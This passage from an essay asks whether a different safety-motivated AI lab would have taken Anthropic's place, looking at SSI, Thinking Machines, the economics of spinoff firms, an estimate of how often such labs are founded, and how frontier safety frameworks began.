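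### Billions of dollars and a rumoured model

Investors were willing to wait for a product. In September 2024, three months after its founding, SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, although Gross, then its chief executive, told Reuters that a product was probably a few years away (The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*). The round was eight times the size of Anthropic's first. By April 2025, SSI had raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. It had about 20 employees that spring, so investors valued it at roughly $1.5 billion per employee. The article *Safe Superintelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki attributes this valuation largely to Sutskever's reputation.

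Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta's superintelligence lab that summer. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president.

On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply it with its newest Vera Rubin systems. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* put it at $5 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西 (*Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注*, 2026).

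Safe Superintelligence's three publicly known funding rounds total about $8 billion. The data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total nearer to $12 billion. Even the larger figure is modest by 2026 standards, since it would cover only about nine weeks of the computing spending Anthropic has committed to.

In August, SSI seemed close to releasing its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast at the start of the month that the company planned to launch one before September. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had been given access to what would be the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the lab. Other people connected his post with a rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning,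 which would let a model keep changing its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, as it reads and works. Today's models stop learning when their training ends and keep new information only in a temporary memory.

Such a model would raise its own safety problem. Labs normally release the same model they tested, but one that keeps learning might lose old skills or restraints after testing. Globes reports that some experts thought SSI had solved this problem, but they were guessing about a system they had not seen.

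On 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI still had no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave it a 5% chance of showing anything before the end of the year, down from 38% in August. In *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031, a decade after Anthropic's founding. These forecasts should probably not carry much weight, because SSI is so secretive and the first forecast changed so much after August.

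That leaves the test of reach undecided. Nvidia's engineers or executives looked at SSI's secret research and then Nvidia invested heavily, which is some evidence that the research is good. But Nvidia also sells the chips SSI will need, and Globes suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them, so the investment is weaker evidence than a model that other people could test. Until this year SSI was also short of computing power compared with the leading labs, so its first release might well be worse than the best models even if its ideas are new.

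SSI also needs a technology giant. It began using Google's chips in 2025 and now depends on Nvidia's, and Alphabet is an investor too. According to Globes, some of its backers are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. His plan was meant to protect SSI from such pressure, and it has perhaps worked so far, since he has not given way.

### Thinking Machines Lab and the cost of keeping researchers

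Murati left OpenAI a few months after Sutskever and started Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, in what was then Silicon Valley's largest seed round. She describes its aim as AI that people can "shape and make their own", so it is doubtful whether it counts as a safety-motivated lab. It still shows what happens to a new lab that competes for frontier researchers this late.

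Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, went to Meta within months of the round. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) think money was probably a large part of the reason. Richer companies could pay in cash or in shares that employees could soon sell, and Meta had reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. A new lab offers shares that might one day be worth billions or nothing. Kahn and Goldman add that new labs may struggle to get enough chips, and that people used to frequent launches may dislike working without a clear product.

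Thinking Machines had released Tinker, a tool for adapting open models, and several research papers. SSI had released nothing, yet Gross is the only one of its three founders to have left. Sutskever's reputation may have helped, or SSI may have attracted people who cared less about launches and quick money. Thinking Machines has a similar deal with NVIDIA for at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, which suggests that the departures did not ruin the company.

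Anthropic's seven founders faced much less of this in 2021. A rival could have offered them more money, but nobody was yet paying researchers enormous sums, and they had years to build the company before anyone did. A replacement founded in 2024 would have needed founders who could turn down that kind of money. Without Anthropic, it would have had one fewer competitor, but Meta, Google and OpenAI would still have been hiring.

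### Whether Sutskever would have left sooner

Without Anthropic, Sutskever might have founded SSI before 2024. He may have waited because Anthropic was already doing what he wanted done.

There is little sign of this. He was at OpenAI when the Amodeis left in December 2020, and he sat on its board, which had reportedly refused the Amodei group's request to remove Altman. He could have gone with them or started something of his own, but he stayed for more than three years. He had turned down a Google offer of $6 million a year to join OpenAI, and he told the court he felt he had put his life into it. He also had a financial stake, worth about $7 billion by May 2026, though he could not have known in 2020 that it would become so valuable.

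By his own account, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman since at least late 2022, and his post with Leike on controlling superhuman AI appeared in 2023. So both his distrust of Altman and his public emphasis on control seem to date mostly from around ChatGPT's release and after. He may have had earlier doubts that he never mentioned in court, but there's no obvious moment in 2021 when he was ready to leave.

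In 2023, Sutskever was still trying to change OpenAI rather than leave it, and SSI exists because he failed. If the board had prepared better and kept Altman out, Sutskever would probably have stayed at a company run more to his liking, and the superalignment team might have survived. SSI's founding therefore required Sutskever to lose faith in Altman, the board to act on his evidence, and Altman to return anyway, and it would be rash to count on all of that happening by a particular date.

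If Anthropic had not been founded, these events might have gone differently, because the seven founders would have been elsewhere. If they had stayed at OpenAI, unhappy, Sutskever would have had powerful allies, including the people who led the training of GPT-3. Together they might have confronted Altman in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT made him famous and before most of the staff had shares worth fighting for. They might have won and made OpenAI itself the safety-minded frontier lab, or lost and left as a larger group than either Anthropic's or SSI's founders. If the seven had instead scattered to universities and other companies, Sutskever would probably have followed much the same path, leaving OpenAI and founding SSI in 2024.

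One can imagine Sutskever leaving one or two years earlier, but only together with Anthropic's founders, and the replacement would then be a delayed Anthropic that included him. There is little reason to expect that he would have started a lab on his own much before the middle of 2024.

### Anthropic's part in the crisis and in the fundraising

SSI is evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic only if Anthropic did not help cause SSI's founding, and it may have helped in several ways.

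In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a study for a research centre at Georgetown University of how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, because the launch of ChatGPT had seemed to push other companies into cutting corners. Anthropic had delayed Claude's release, and the paper treated the delay as a costly signal, one that is credible because the sender gives something up. The *New York Times* reported the next month that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper, and that OpenAI's leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether she should leave the board.

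Without Anthropic, Toner could not have made this comparison, but it seems to have been at most one of several causes of the events that led to SSI. Anthropic delayed Claude, Toner praised the delay, Altman turned on Toner, the board turned on Altman, and Sutskever eventually founded SSI. But Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for about a year when he voted for it, and the paper came out only a month before the vote. A quarrel over a think-tank study also could not have filled his 52 pages. The paper may have sharpened the conflict or affected its timing, and perhaps it made Toner more willing to listen, but her testimony that no single event was responsible seems right.

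Sutskever confirmed at the trial that, after Altman was removed, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" about it. If the merger had gone through, the people who left OpenAI in 2020 would have been running it three years later, and Sutskever would have worked for Amodei or gone elsewhere.

The talks show how highly OpenAI's directors thought of Anthropic, but they came after the dismissal and produced no merger, so they did not cause Sutskever's departure. Nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that the directors acted more boldly because they knew they could turn to a trusted rival. That remains conceivable, but a board with a merger ready in advance would presumably have handled the weekend better.

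SSI's fundraising is harder to separate from Anthropic's example. By September 2024 Anthropic had shown that a group from OpenAI could start from nothing, reach the frontier and attract billions from Amazon and Google. Investors deciding whether to give Sutskever $1 billion surely knew this, and it could easily have made them more comfortable with the decision.

On the other hand, investors had many other reasons to back SSI. ChatGPT had shown how much a leading model could be worth, and Sutskever had helped create the models behind it. Inflection and xAI had raised billions without being much like Anthropic. Sequoia, which joined SSI's first round, had already invested in OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, so it presumably wasn't looking for another careful lab to support. These investors seem to have been betting on a famous scientist,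 and they would probably have done so if Anthropic had never existed. Some of the money that went to Anthropic would also have been available to invest elsewhere.

The same applies to staff. Leike had led the superalignment team with Sutskever and joined Anthropic at about the time SSI was forming. Without Anthropic, he would have been an obvious hire for SSI, and John Schulman might have been another. A lab led by Sutskever and Leike would have had a stronger claim to Anthropic's place than the SSI that exists.

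On balance, SSI looks mostly independent of Anthropic, though both grew out of OpenAI and quarrels with its chief executive. In May 2024 Sutskever could have joined Anthropic, which shared his worry about safety and had far more computing power than a new company could have obtained. He started a lab anyway, which suggests that the existence of one safety-motivated lab need not stop an eminent researcher from wanting to run another.

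### SSI in Anthropic's roles

By the time Anthropic was as old as SSI is now, it had released Claude, described Constitutional AI and published its views on safety. Anthropic's first two years or so were unusually productive, and SSI set out to work differently, but SSI has still filled little of Anthropic's place so far.

SSI has no known frontier model and has published no safety research, though Sutskever has left open publishing work on the safety of superintelligence while keeping the rest private (FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026)). This secrecy will seem a minor fault if Sutskever turns out to have solved the problem of controlling powerful systems. In the meantime, though, other labs are training such systems, and they can use Anthropic's interpretability work but not anything SSI has learned.

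Secrecy also limits what SSI could do through a frontier safety framework, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping its word without knowing something about its models. If rivals copied Anthropic's rules, they did so after watching Anthropic follow them while selling a successful product. A company with no product cannot show that, however strict its internal rules are.

SSI is similarly limited in politics. Anthropic's quarrel with the US Department of Defense mattered because the department was using Claude and wanted to keep using it with fewer restrictions. SSI has no such customer, so it has no comparable demand to refuse. Sutskever is famous enough for politicians to listen to him, as they listen to Bengio, but he would be speaking as a scientist, without a business whose behaviour he could cite as an example.

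SSI comes closest to Anthropic as a place to work. It had roughly 50 staff in 2026, slightly more than Anthropic had in April 2022, and its founders want to keep the team small. It could perhaps have hired most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, but not the hundreds who have worked at Anthropic since. Those who joined would so far have had to stop publishing.

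## What the foundings share, and how soon another would have come

The record so far consists of eight labs and one failed attempt. Inflection's founders did not quite give the danger of AI as a main reason for starting their lab, but it is similar enough to keep in the comparison.

| Lab | Date | Trigger | Parent organisation | Money | Frontier reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Founders' wish to build AGI, and worry about its dangers | None | £2 million at first, later Google's | Yes, inside Google |
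| OpenAI | 2015 | Distrust of Google's control over DeepMind | None | $1 billion promised; $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 | Yes, in 2020 |
| DeepMind's attempted spinout | 2015–2021 | Failure of Google's oversight board | Google | $5 billion planned, $1 billion of it pledged | Never founded |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Distrust of OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | $124 million first round | Yes |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Plan for a personal AI, after DeepMind's talks with Google failed | None; two founders from DeepMind | $1.3 billion in 2023 | Came close in 2024 |
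| Conjecture | 2022 | Belief that AGI would come soon | None; two founders from EleutherAI | About $10 million in 2022 | No, by choice |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk's quarrel with OpenAI, and his view that a pause was unrealistic | None; staff from several labs | $12 billion in 2024 | Yes, in 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Failed attempt to remove Altman | OpenAI | $1 billion first round, about $8 billion by 2026 | Nothing released |
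| LawZero | 2025 | Bengio's alarm at ChatGPT | None | Nearly $30 million | No, by choice |

### Trying to change the leadership, then leaving

Five of the labs began in much the same way. Someone close to a leading lab came to distrust the people who controlled it, tried to change that control, failed, and started again elsewhere. Musk tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind and then co-founded OpenAI. Two years later he tried to take over OpenAI, left when the others refused, and eventually founded xAI. Amodei's group reportedly asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out before they left. Sutskever got further, since the board did dismiss Altman, but what Hetzner (2024) called a "failed November mutiny" collapsed within days. Inflection fits the pattern less closely, because Suleyman and Hoffman had worked on DeepMind's plan to leave Google and started their own company after Google refused.

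For most of these people, then, founding a lab was a second choice. They were worried about AI, but they started a new lab only after trying and failing to fix the old one. Because those attempts might have succeeded, any particular founding looks rather accidental. But people kept making such attempts, and the attempts usually failed.

Conjecture and LawZero began differently. Leahy and Bengio had no leading lab to reform, and neither tried to build a frontier model. With so few cases this could be chance, but an obvious explanation is that people who have fought over control of a frontier lab usually know how to build frontier models and want to keep doing so, while worried outsiders are more likely to start a research institute.

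Most insiders who lose faith in a lab never start another. Leike and Schulman took jobs at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complained that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes him urging other researchers to call for different conditions, but mentions no plan for a new lab. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development.

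An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, had already suggested what Coxon might have done. It proposes that Anthropic's worried staff found a safer lab, with a nonprofit board that can dismiss the chief executive and a big technology company to supply the computers. The joke is that the post presents this plan as new, when its readers had watched OpenAI try it.

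### Spinoffs caused by disagreement

Economists have found similar behaviour in older industries. In many, former employees of existing firms start a fifth or more of the new companies, and these spinoffs tend to do better than other newcomers. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, Klepper and Thompson (2009) found that most founders of the leading spinoffs in cars, semiconductors and lasers had quarrelled with their employers over technology or management.

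Ransom Olds had to give control of his company to a wealthy businessman, Samuel Smith, to pay for its move into cars. They clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and Olds was out by 1904. He founded a rival, and other senior people left the firm too over the next few years. Fairchild, the first great chip company in Silicon Valley, began when eight people quit another firm in 1957. It produced 24 spinoffs. The head of production left in 1967 to run National, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968, and the head of marketing founded AMD in 1969 after clashing with a chief executive hired from outside.

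Klepper and Thompson turned these stories into a model. A firm has to choose a strategy, $x$, without knowing the best one, $\theta$. Its value is

$$v = A - (\theta - x)^2,$$

where $A$ is the most the firm could be worth, so a mistake twice as large costs four times as much. Each manager forms a belief about $\theta$ from experience, and the firm adopts a weighted average of these beliefs, with more weight on the more influential managers. A manager whose own belief is a distance $\Delta$ from the firm's strategy thinks the firm is wasting $\Delta^2$. If starting a new firm costs $k$, the manager leaves as soon as $\Delta^2$ reaches $k$.

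Suppose a head of research thinks the right strategy is 10, all her colleagues think it is 2, and her opinion carries a fifth of the weight. The firm settles on 3.6. That is 6.4 away from what she wants, and she estimates the firm's loss as the square of that distance, about 41. If starting a firm costs 50, she stays. Then a large investor arrives, and the weight of her opinion falls to a twentieth. The firm moves to 2.4, her estimate of the loss rises to about 58, and she leaves, although nobody has changed their mind about the right strategy.

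This explains why spinoffs become more common around the time a firm gets a new owner or chief executive. In the industries studied, they also became more common as firms aged, up to about 14 years. In the model, like-minded people start a firm, their experiences lead them to disagree, and the evidence takes much longer to bring them back into agreement. OpenAI was five years old when Anthropic's founders left and eight when Sutskever did. Microsoft had become its main investor before Anthropic's founders left. OpenAI was also one of the best labs in the world, and better firms produce more spinoffs.

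The cost $k$ helps explain why DeepMind's founders stayed. They probably disagreed with Google at least as strongly as Amodei disagreed with Altman, but British employment contracts and their wish to keep the whole lab together made their $k$ far higher. Klepper and Thompson think it might be wise to restrict contracts that stop people from joining competitors, because such contracts keep good ideas inside firms that will not use them. For a frontier lab, $k$ has also risen steeply since 2021, which may be one reason worried researchers in 2026 sign letters and resign rather than start new labs.

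The model fits the founders' motives less well. In the model, everyone wants to maximize the firm's value and reports their beliefs honestly. But Sutskever accused Altman of lying, and Amodei says there is no point in arguing with people you do not trust. Their disputes were partly about the lab's purpose and whether its leaders meant what they said. Such disputes are hard to represent as different estimates of $\theta$.

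The model is also not evidence that the people who left were right. Rational managers who told each other their beliefs would normally end up agreeing, so to get a lasting disagreement, Klepper and Thompson assume that the dissenter has better information and that the others cannot recognise this. Their case studies have a similar limit, because they cover successful spinoffs and leave out people who quarrelled, stayed, and were later glad they had.

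A related model may fit safety-motivated labs better. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points out that many people leave a firm to continue with an old idea that it is abandoning. Sutskever's promise of "one goal and one product" resembles OpenAI's early purpose more than anything new. Anthropic's founders likewise thought they were taking safety more seriously than OpenAI, which had once promised to take it seriously.

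On either model, preventing one founding doesn't resolve the disagreement behind it. If Noyce and Moore had stayed at Fairchild in 1968, the company's distant owner and its trouble turning research into products would still have driven other people out, as they did in 1967 and 1969. But Intel might well never have existed. The comparison suggests that someone else would have left OpenAI sooner or later, but it gives little reason to think they would have built a company comparable to Anthropic.

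### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton studied a broader version of the claim that someone else would have filled Anthropic's place. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted thousands of cases in which scientists had independently made the same discovery. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 such cases in 1922. Merton thought this pattern showed that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. He also pointed out that people had been independently rediscovering this idea for centuries.

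Merton claimed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person made (quoted in the post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that when one person made a discovery, others had usually been working towards it and stopped when they heard the news. A review in the London Review of Books gives the example of evolution by natural selection. If Darwin had not discovered it, someone else would have, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly did.

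Anthropic might be a case of this. By the end of 2020, researchers knew that language models improved predictably with size, they could buy the chips, and a fair number of people were worried about AI's risks. The basic plan, to build AI before someone worse did, was also familiar. Altman had proposed it in 2015, and DeepMind's founders had thought along similar lines before him. Researchers who might have tried the same thing in 2022 could see that Anthropic had already done it, and many of them applied for jobs there.

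Merton's theory explains the plan better than the company. Calculus is the same whether Newton or Leibniz discovers it, but a lab depends on who runs it and who pays for it. Timing also matters more for a lab, because one that starts three years late has to catch up with competitors. And Merton's examples support his theory because the scientists had no contact with each other, while many of the founders and funders of these labs had known each other for years.

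His claim about single discoveries is also nearly impossible to refute, because he can call a discovery inevitable if two people make it and say that others were about to make it if only one does. The claim that someone would have founded Anthropic anyway has the same problem, since it can explain both the labs that exist and the ones that do not. It is useful only if it includes a date or a probability.

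Merton thought a scientific genius was equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries, probably more slowly. Anthropic's place might similarly have been filled by several others, with Conjecture doing more of the interpretability research, xAI or Inflection training frontier models, and Bengio advising governments. Most of Anthropic's roles would then have been filled, but no single lab would have combined them.

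### A rough founding rate

Neither theory gives a date, but the number of foundings so far can provide rough odds. The simplest approach treats foundings as random events that happen at a steady average rate. If the founding rate is $r$ labs a year, the chance of at least one founding within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-rt}.$$

The period runs from DeepMind's founding in September 2010 to December 2026, about 16.2 years. The count of foundings excludes DeepMind, because including the founding that starts the period would inflate the rate. It also excludes Anthropic, because the question is what would have happened without it, and DeepMind's attempted spinout, because it never happened.

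A strict count includes only OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose founders gave safety as a main reason for starting them and set out to build the most powerful systems. Two labs in 16.2 years is 0.12 a year, or 0.37 expected foundings over three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one founding in three years is 31% ($1 - e^{-0.37}$). A broad count adds Inflection, Conjecture, xAI and LawZero.

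| Labs counted | Number | Rate per year | Chance within three years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: OpenAI and SSI | 2 | 0.12 | 31% | 46% |
| Strict plus xAI | 3 | 0.19 | 43% | 60% |
| Broad without Inflection | 5 | 0.31 | 60% | 79% |
| Broad | 6 | 0.37 | 67% | 84% |
| Broad, frontier reached: OpenAI and xAI | 2 | 0.12 | 31% | 46% |

If SSI had reached the frontier, it would join OpenAI and xAI in the last row and raise the odds there to 43% and 60%. There is no sign that it has. The new models that Mowshowitz (2026) went through in *AI #195* on 19 November came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

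Someone would more likely than not have founded a lab of this general kind within three years, but a lab that would ever reach the frontier was much less likely. The last row gives the chance that someone would found such a lab within three years, not the chance that it would reach the frontier by then. OpenAI took more than four years after its launch to reach the frontier, and xAI took two.

### How much the calculation can bear

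Two foundings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.45 foundings a year, so the chance of one within three years could be as low as 4% or as high as 74%. Even with the six labs in the broad count, the range is 34% to 91%.

Sutskever co-founded both labs in the strict count, and Musk co-founded both labs that reached the frontier, so neither pair provides two separate examples. A rate based on either pair may mostly measure how often one unusual man starts an AI lab. The broad count is better evidence in that it covers more founders, but the additional founders come from labs that could have filled only part of Anthropic's place.

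People will also disagree about which labs to count. xAI meets the definition of a safety-motivated lab, and the strict count leaves it out only because Musk had so many other motives. Someone who thinks Musk was sincere in 2023 should use 43%, and someone who thinks a lab must have tried to reach the frontier should leave out Conjecture and LawZero. Judgment calls like these move the three-year figure by more than thirty percentage points.

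The assumption of a steady rate is false, because money became much easier to raise after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, describes a wave of "NeoLabs" founded by well-known researchers, and says that SSI's staff and the capital they would attract mattered more than anything the company had demonstrated. Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, launched publicly with $130 million, almost the same as Anthropic's first round. Seven months later it raised $2 billion, according to FutureSearch. Anthropic raised $580 million in its second round, about eleven months after its first.

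In the 12.2 years before ChatGPT's release, people founded one lab on the strict count and three on the broad count. In the four years since, they have founded the same numbers again, so both rates have tripled. Using a separate rate for each period, instead of one for the whole record, lowers the chance of a strict founding between January 2021 and ChatGPT's release from 21% to 15%, and of a broad one from 51% to 38%. Over the full five years from January 2021, it raises the chances to 60% and 94%. A replacement was therefore fairly likely, but it was also fairly likely to come only after the race to build chatbots had begun.

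Easier money does not necessarily produce safety-motivated labs, though. Reflection and Thinking Machines each raised $2 billion in a single round after ChatGPT, but neither they nor Discovery Loop clearly began out of concern about the dangers of AI. On the strict count, the rate since 2022 is higher only because of SSI.

The calculation also gives no weight to what was happening at OpenAI in December 2020, because it averages over sixteen years. A senior group there had lost faith in Altman and knew how to train frontier models. They would still have been unhappy if Anthropic had not been founded, and a few of them might have tried again in 2022. This is a reason to think the calculated odds are too low for those years.

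### Anthropic's effect on later foundings

The formula assumes that one founding does not affect the chance of another. Anthropic probably did affect the chance of later labs being founded, and it could have both raised and lowered that chance.

There is some reason to think Anthropic encouraged the later foundings. In the roughly ten years between DeepMind's founding and the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI, people founded only one other lab in the broad count. In the six years since, they have founded five. The earlier record, the only part Anthropic cannot have influenced, gives a 25% chance of a founding within three years, while the later record gives 92%. Anthropic showed investors that a group could leave OpenAI and catch up with it. It also gave Google and OpenAI another competitor, which may have intensified the race and persuaded others to join before it was too late.

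It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to Anthropic, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out in the same period. Inflection and Conjecture started in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have caused them. Conjecture compared its research with Anthropic's when it launched, but its founders had already spent more than a year trying to copy GPT-3. Suleyman and Hoffman had wanted an independent lab since about 2016. Musk was reacting to OpenAI and Google, Bengio to ChatGPT, and Sutskever to Altman. In every case the main cause seems to have been something other than Anthropic, though Anthropic may have made some of these labs easier to fund. It could also have affected them indirectly, if the false rumour about its plans made OpenAI release ChatGPT early.

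Anthropic also took people and money that other labs could have used, including Leike and the investments by Bankman-Fried and Amazon. There is no record of labs that never started because their likely founders took jobs at Anthropic, so this effect is easy to underestimate.

A crude calculation can account for both effects. If two of the five later labs would not have existed without Anthropic, the broad count falls to four, and the chance of a founding within three years falls from 67% to 52%. If Anthropic instead prevented two labs that would otherwise have started, the count rises to eight and the chance to 77%. An error of this size in either direction changes the estimate less than the choice between the strict and broad counts does.

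The effects probably fell on different kinds of lab. People who wanted to make money from chatbots could learn from Anthropic's success and had little reason to join it, while those who wanted a careful lab at the frontier could apply for a job there. So Anthropic may have increased the number of AI labs overall while reducing the number that most resembled it. If so, the strict rate underestimates how often such labs would have been founded without Anthropic. Given this and the unhappy group at OpenAI, about 40% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a safety-motivated lab with serious prospects of reaching the frontier would have been founded within three years. The evidence is thin enough that 25% or 60% would also be easy to defend.

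### A delay of three years

A lab founded three years after Anthropic would have started in early 2024, a few months before SSI. Its chances of catching up would have depended largely on which late entrant it resembled.

xAI is the encouraging example. If the replacement had matched xAI's speed, it would have reached the frontier in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI's original speed it would arrive in the second half of 2028. But xAI had Musk's money and reputation behind it, and it had fallen behind again by the spring of 2026.

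Labs founded after xAI have not come close to the frontier so far. Thinking Machines began in February 2025, and in October 2026 its best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model capability, according to FutureSearch (2026). An earlier forecast by FutureSearch (2026) said a model would need a score in the mid to high fifties to rank in the top five. Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places at the time.

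FutureSearch has estimated when six new labs will first have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five of a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if independent experts judge it to be as good. Its central estimates include April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection, January 2032 for Thinking Machines and January 2038 for Discovery Loop. The ranges are very wide (2029 to never for Discovery Loop), and the earlier version put SSI at early 2029, so the dates are of little use as predictions. FutureSearch argues more persuasively that a newcomer has to improve faster than the leading labs to close the gap, while those labs are preparing training runs that cost billions of dollars and learning from huge numbers of users.

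Thinking Machines was founded only about two years after xAI, so the chance to catch up seems to have shrunk quickly. Differences in money and founders explain some of this, though we can't say how much. Still, a replacement that started in 2024 would probably have needed funding like xAI's to match its result. Starting three years later could then have delayed reaching the frontier by five years or more.

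In the meantime, OpenAI and Google would have had less competition. Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out, which would have been impossible for a lab founded in 2024. Amazon would have invested elsewhere in 2023 and might have been committed to another lab by the time the replacement needed a partner. The researchers who joined Anthropic in its first three years would have scattered or stayed at OpenAI, where some would have acquired shares worth too much to leave behind. But a lab founded in 2024 could have hired from the many safety researchers who left OpenAI that year, and it would not have had to persuade anyone that language models mattered.

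How much such a delay matters depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks that, if trends continue, AI systems that are superhuman at AI research might or might not arrive within a year. If they do, a replacement that reached the frontier in 2026 would have had only a few months to study the most capable models, and one arriving in 2028 would miss the period it was founded for. If they take another twenty years, the delay would matter much less.

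## Whether a replacement would have acted as Anthropic did

Someone could have founded a lab for the same reasons as Anthropic's founders, taken it to the frontier, and still run it very differently, as Musk did with xAI. Other labs have faced many of the same decisions as Anthropic since 2023, and their choices are a reasonable guide to what a replacement would have done.

### The origin of safety frameworks

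The idea for frontier safety frameworks came from outside the companies that now publish them. ARC Evals, a small group now called METR that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, developed it in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a developer would state in advance which capabilities its safeguards could not yet handle, test its models for them, and stop training or releasing more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind.

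METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could coach a terrorist through making a biological weapon. If the developer could not prevent users from getting this help, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft of the model, it would have to stop developing similar models until it improved its security.

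METR credits much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who would presumably have had the idea even if Anthropic had not existed. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who belongs to the same small circle, for help with the wording.

Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of emerging government policy.

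That same month Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. Her request covered nine areas, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first. The companies replied in late October. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* says that companies should state the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow down or pause, and that several were already putting this into action.

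AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) dates OpenAI's statement for the summit to 26 October. In the statement, OpenAI described plans for its own framework, which it published in December. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each danger as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical.

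Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to produce one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025.

### Anthropic's example and pressure from governments

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Dubach suggests that the companies may simply have been responding to the same regulatory pressure.

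The dates fit Dubach's explanation fairly well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made an announcement just before a summit, and xAI published its draft in the month of the next one, in Paris. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* linked the company's plans to the Bletchley summit and to voluntary commitments that leading labs had made in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the company's framework as progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. But a company would rather credit a government than a rival, just as Anthropic would rather credit itself. And at Seoul, OpenAI said the new commitments matched steps it had already taken, so at least that summit cannot explain its framework.

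The similarity between the frameworks is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than it seems. METR's template already included limits on capability, matching protections, regular tests, a plan to pause and some means of accountability, so companies that worked from it would have written similar documents without reading each other's. The filters Anthropic built to block help with biological weapons are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters, and METR's template had not specified that method.

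Anthropic's example and government pressure probably reinforced each other. Ministers must have found it easier to ask for such policies when one company had already published one. Still, METR expected in September 2023 that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which suggests it knew of others who were interested. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also helped write *Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al.), which proposed that developers assess a model's risks before deployment and use the results to decide whether to release it. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have published a framework by the Seoul summit at the latest, a delay of several months or perhaps less.

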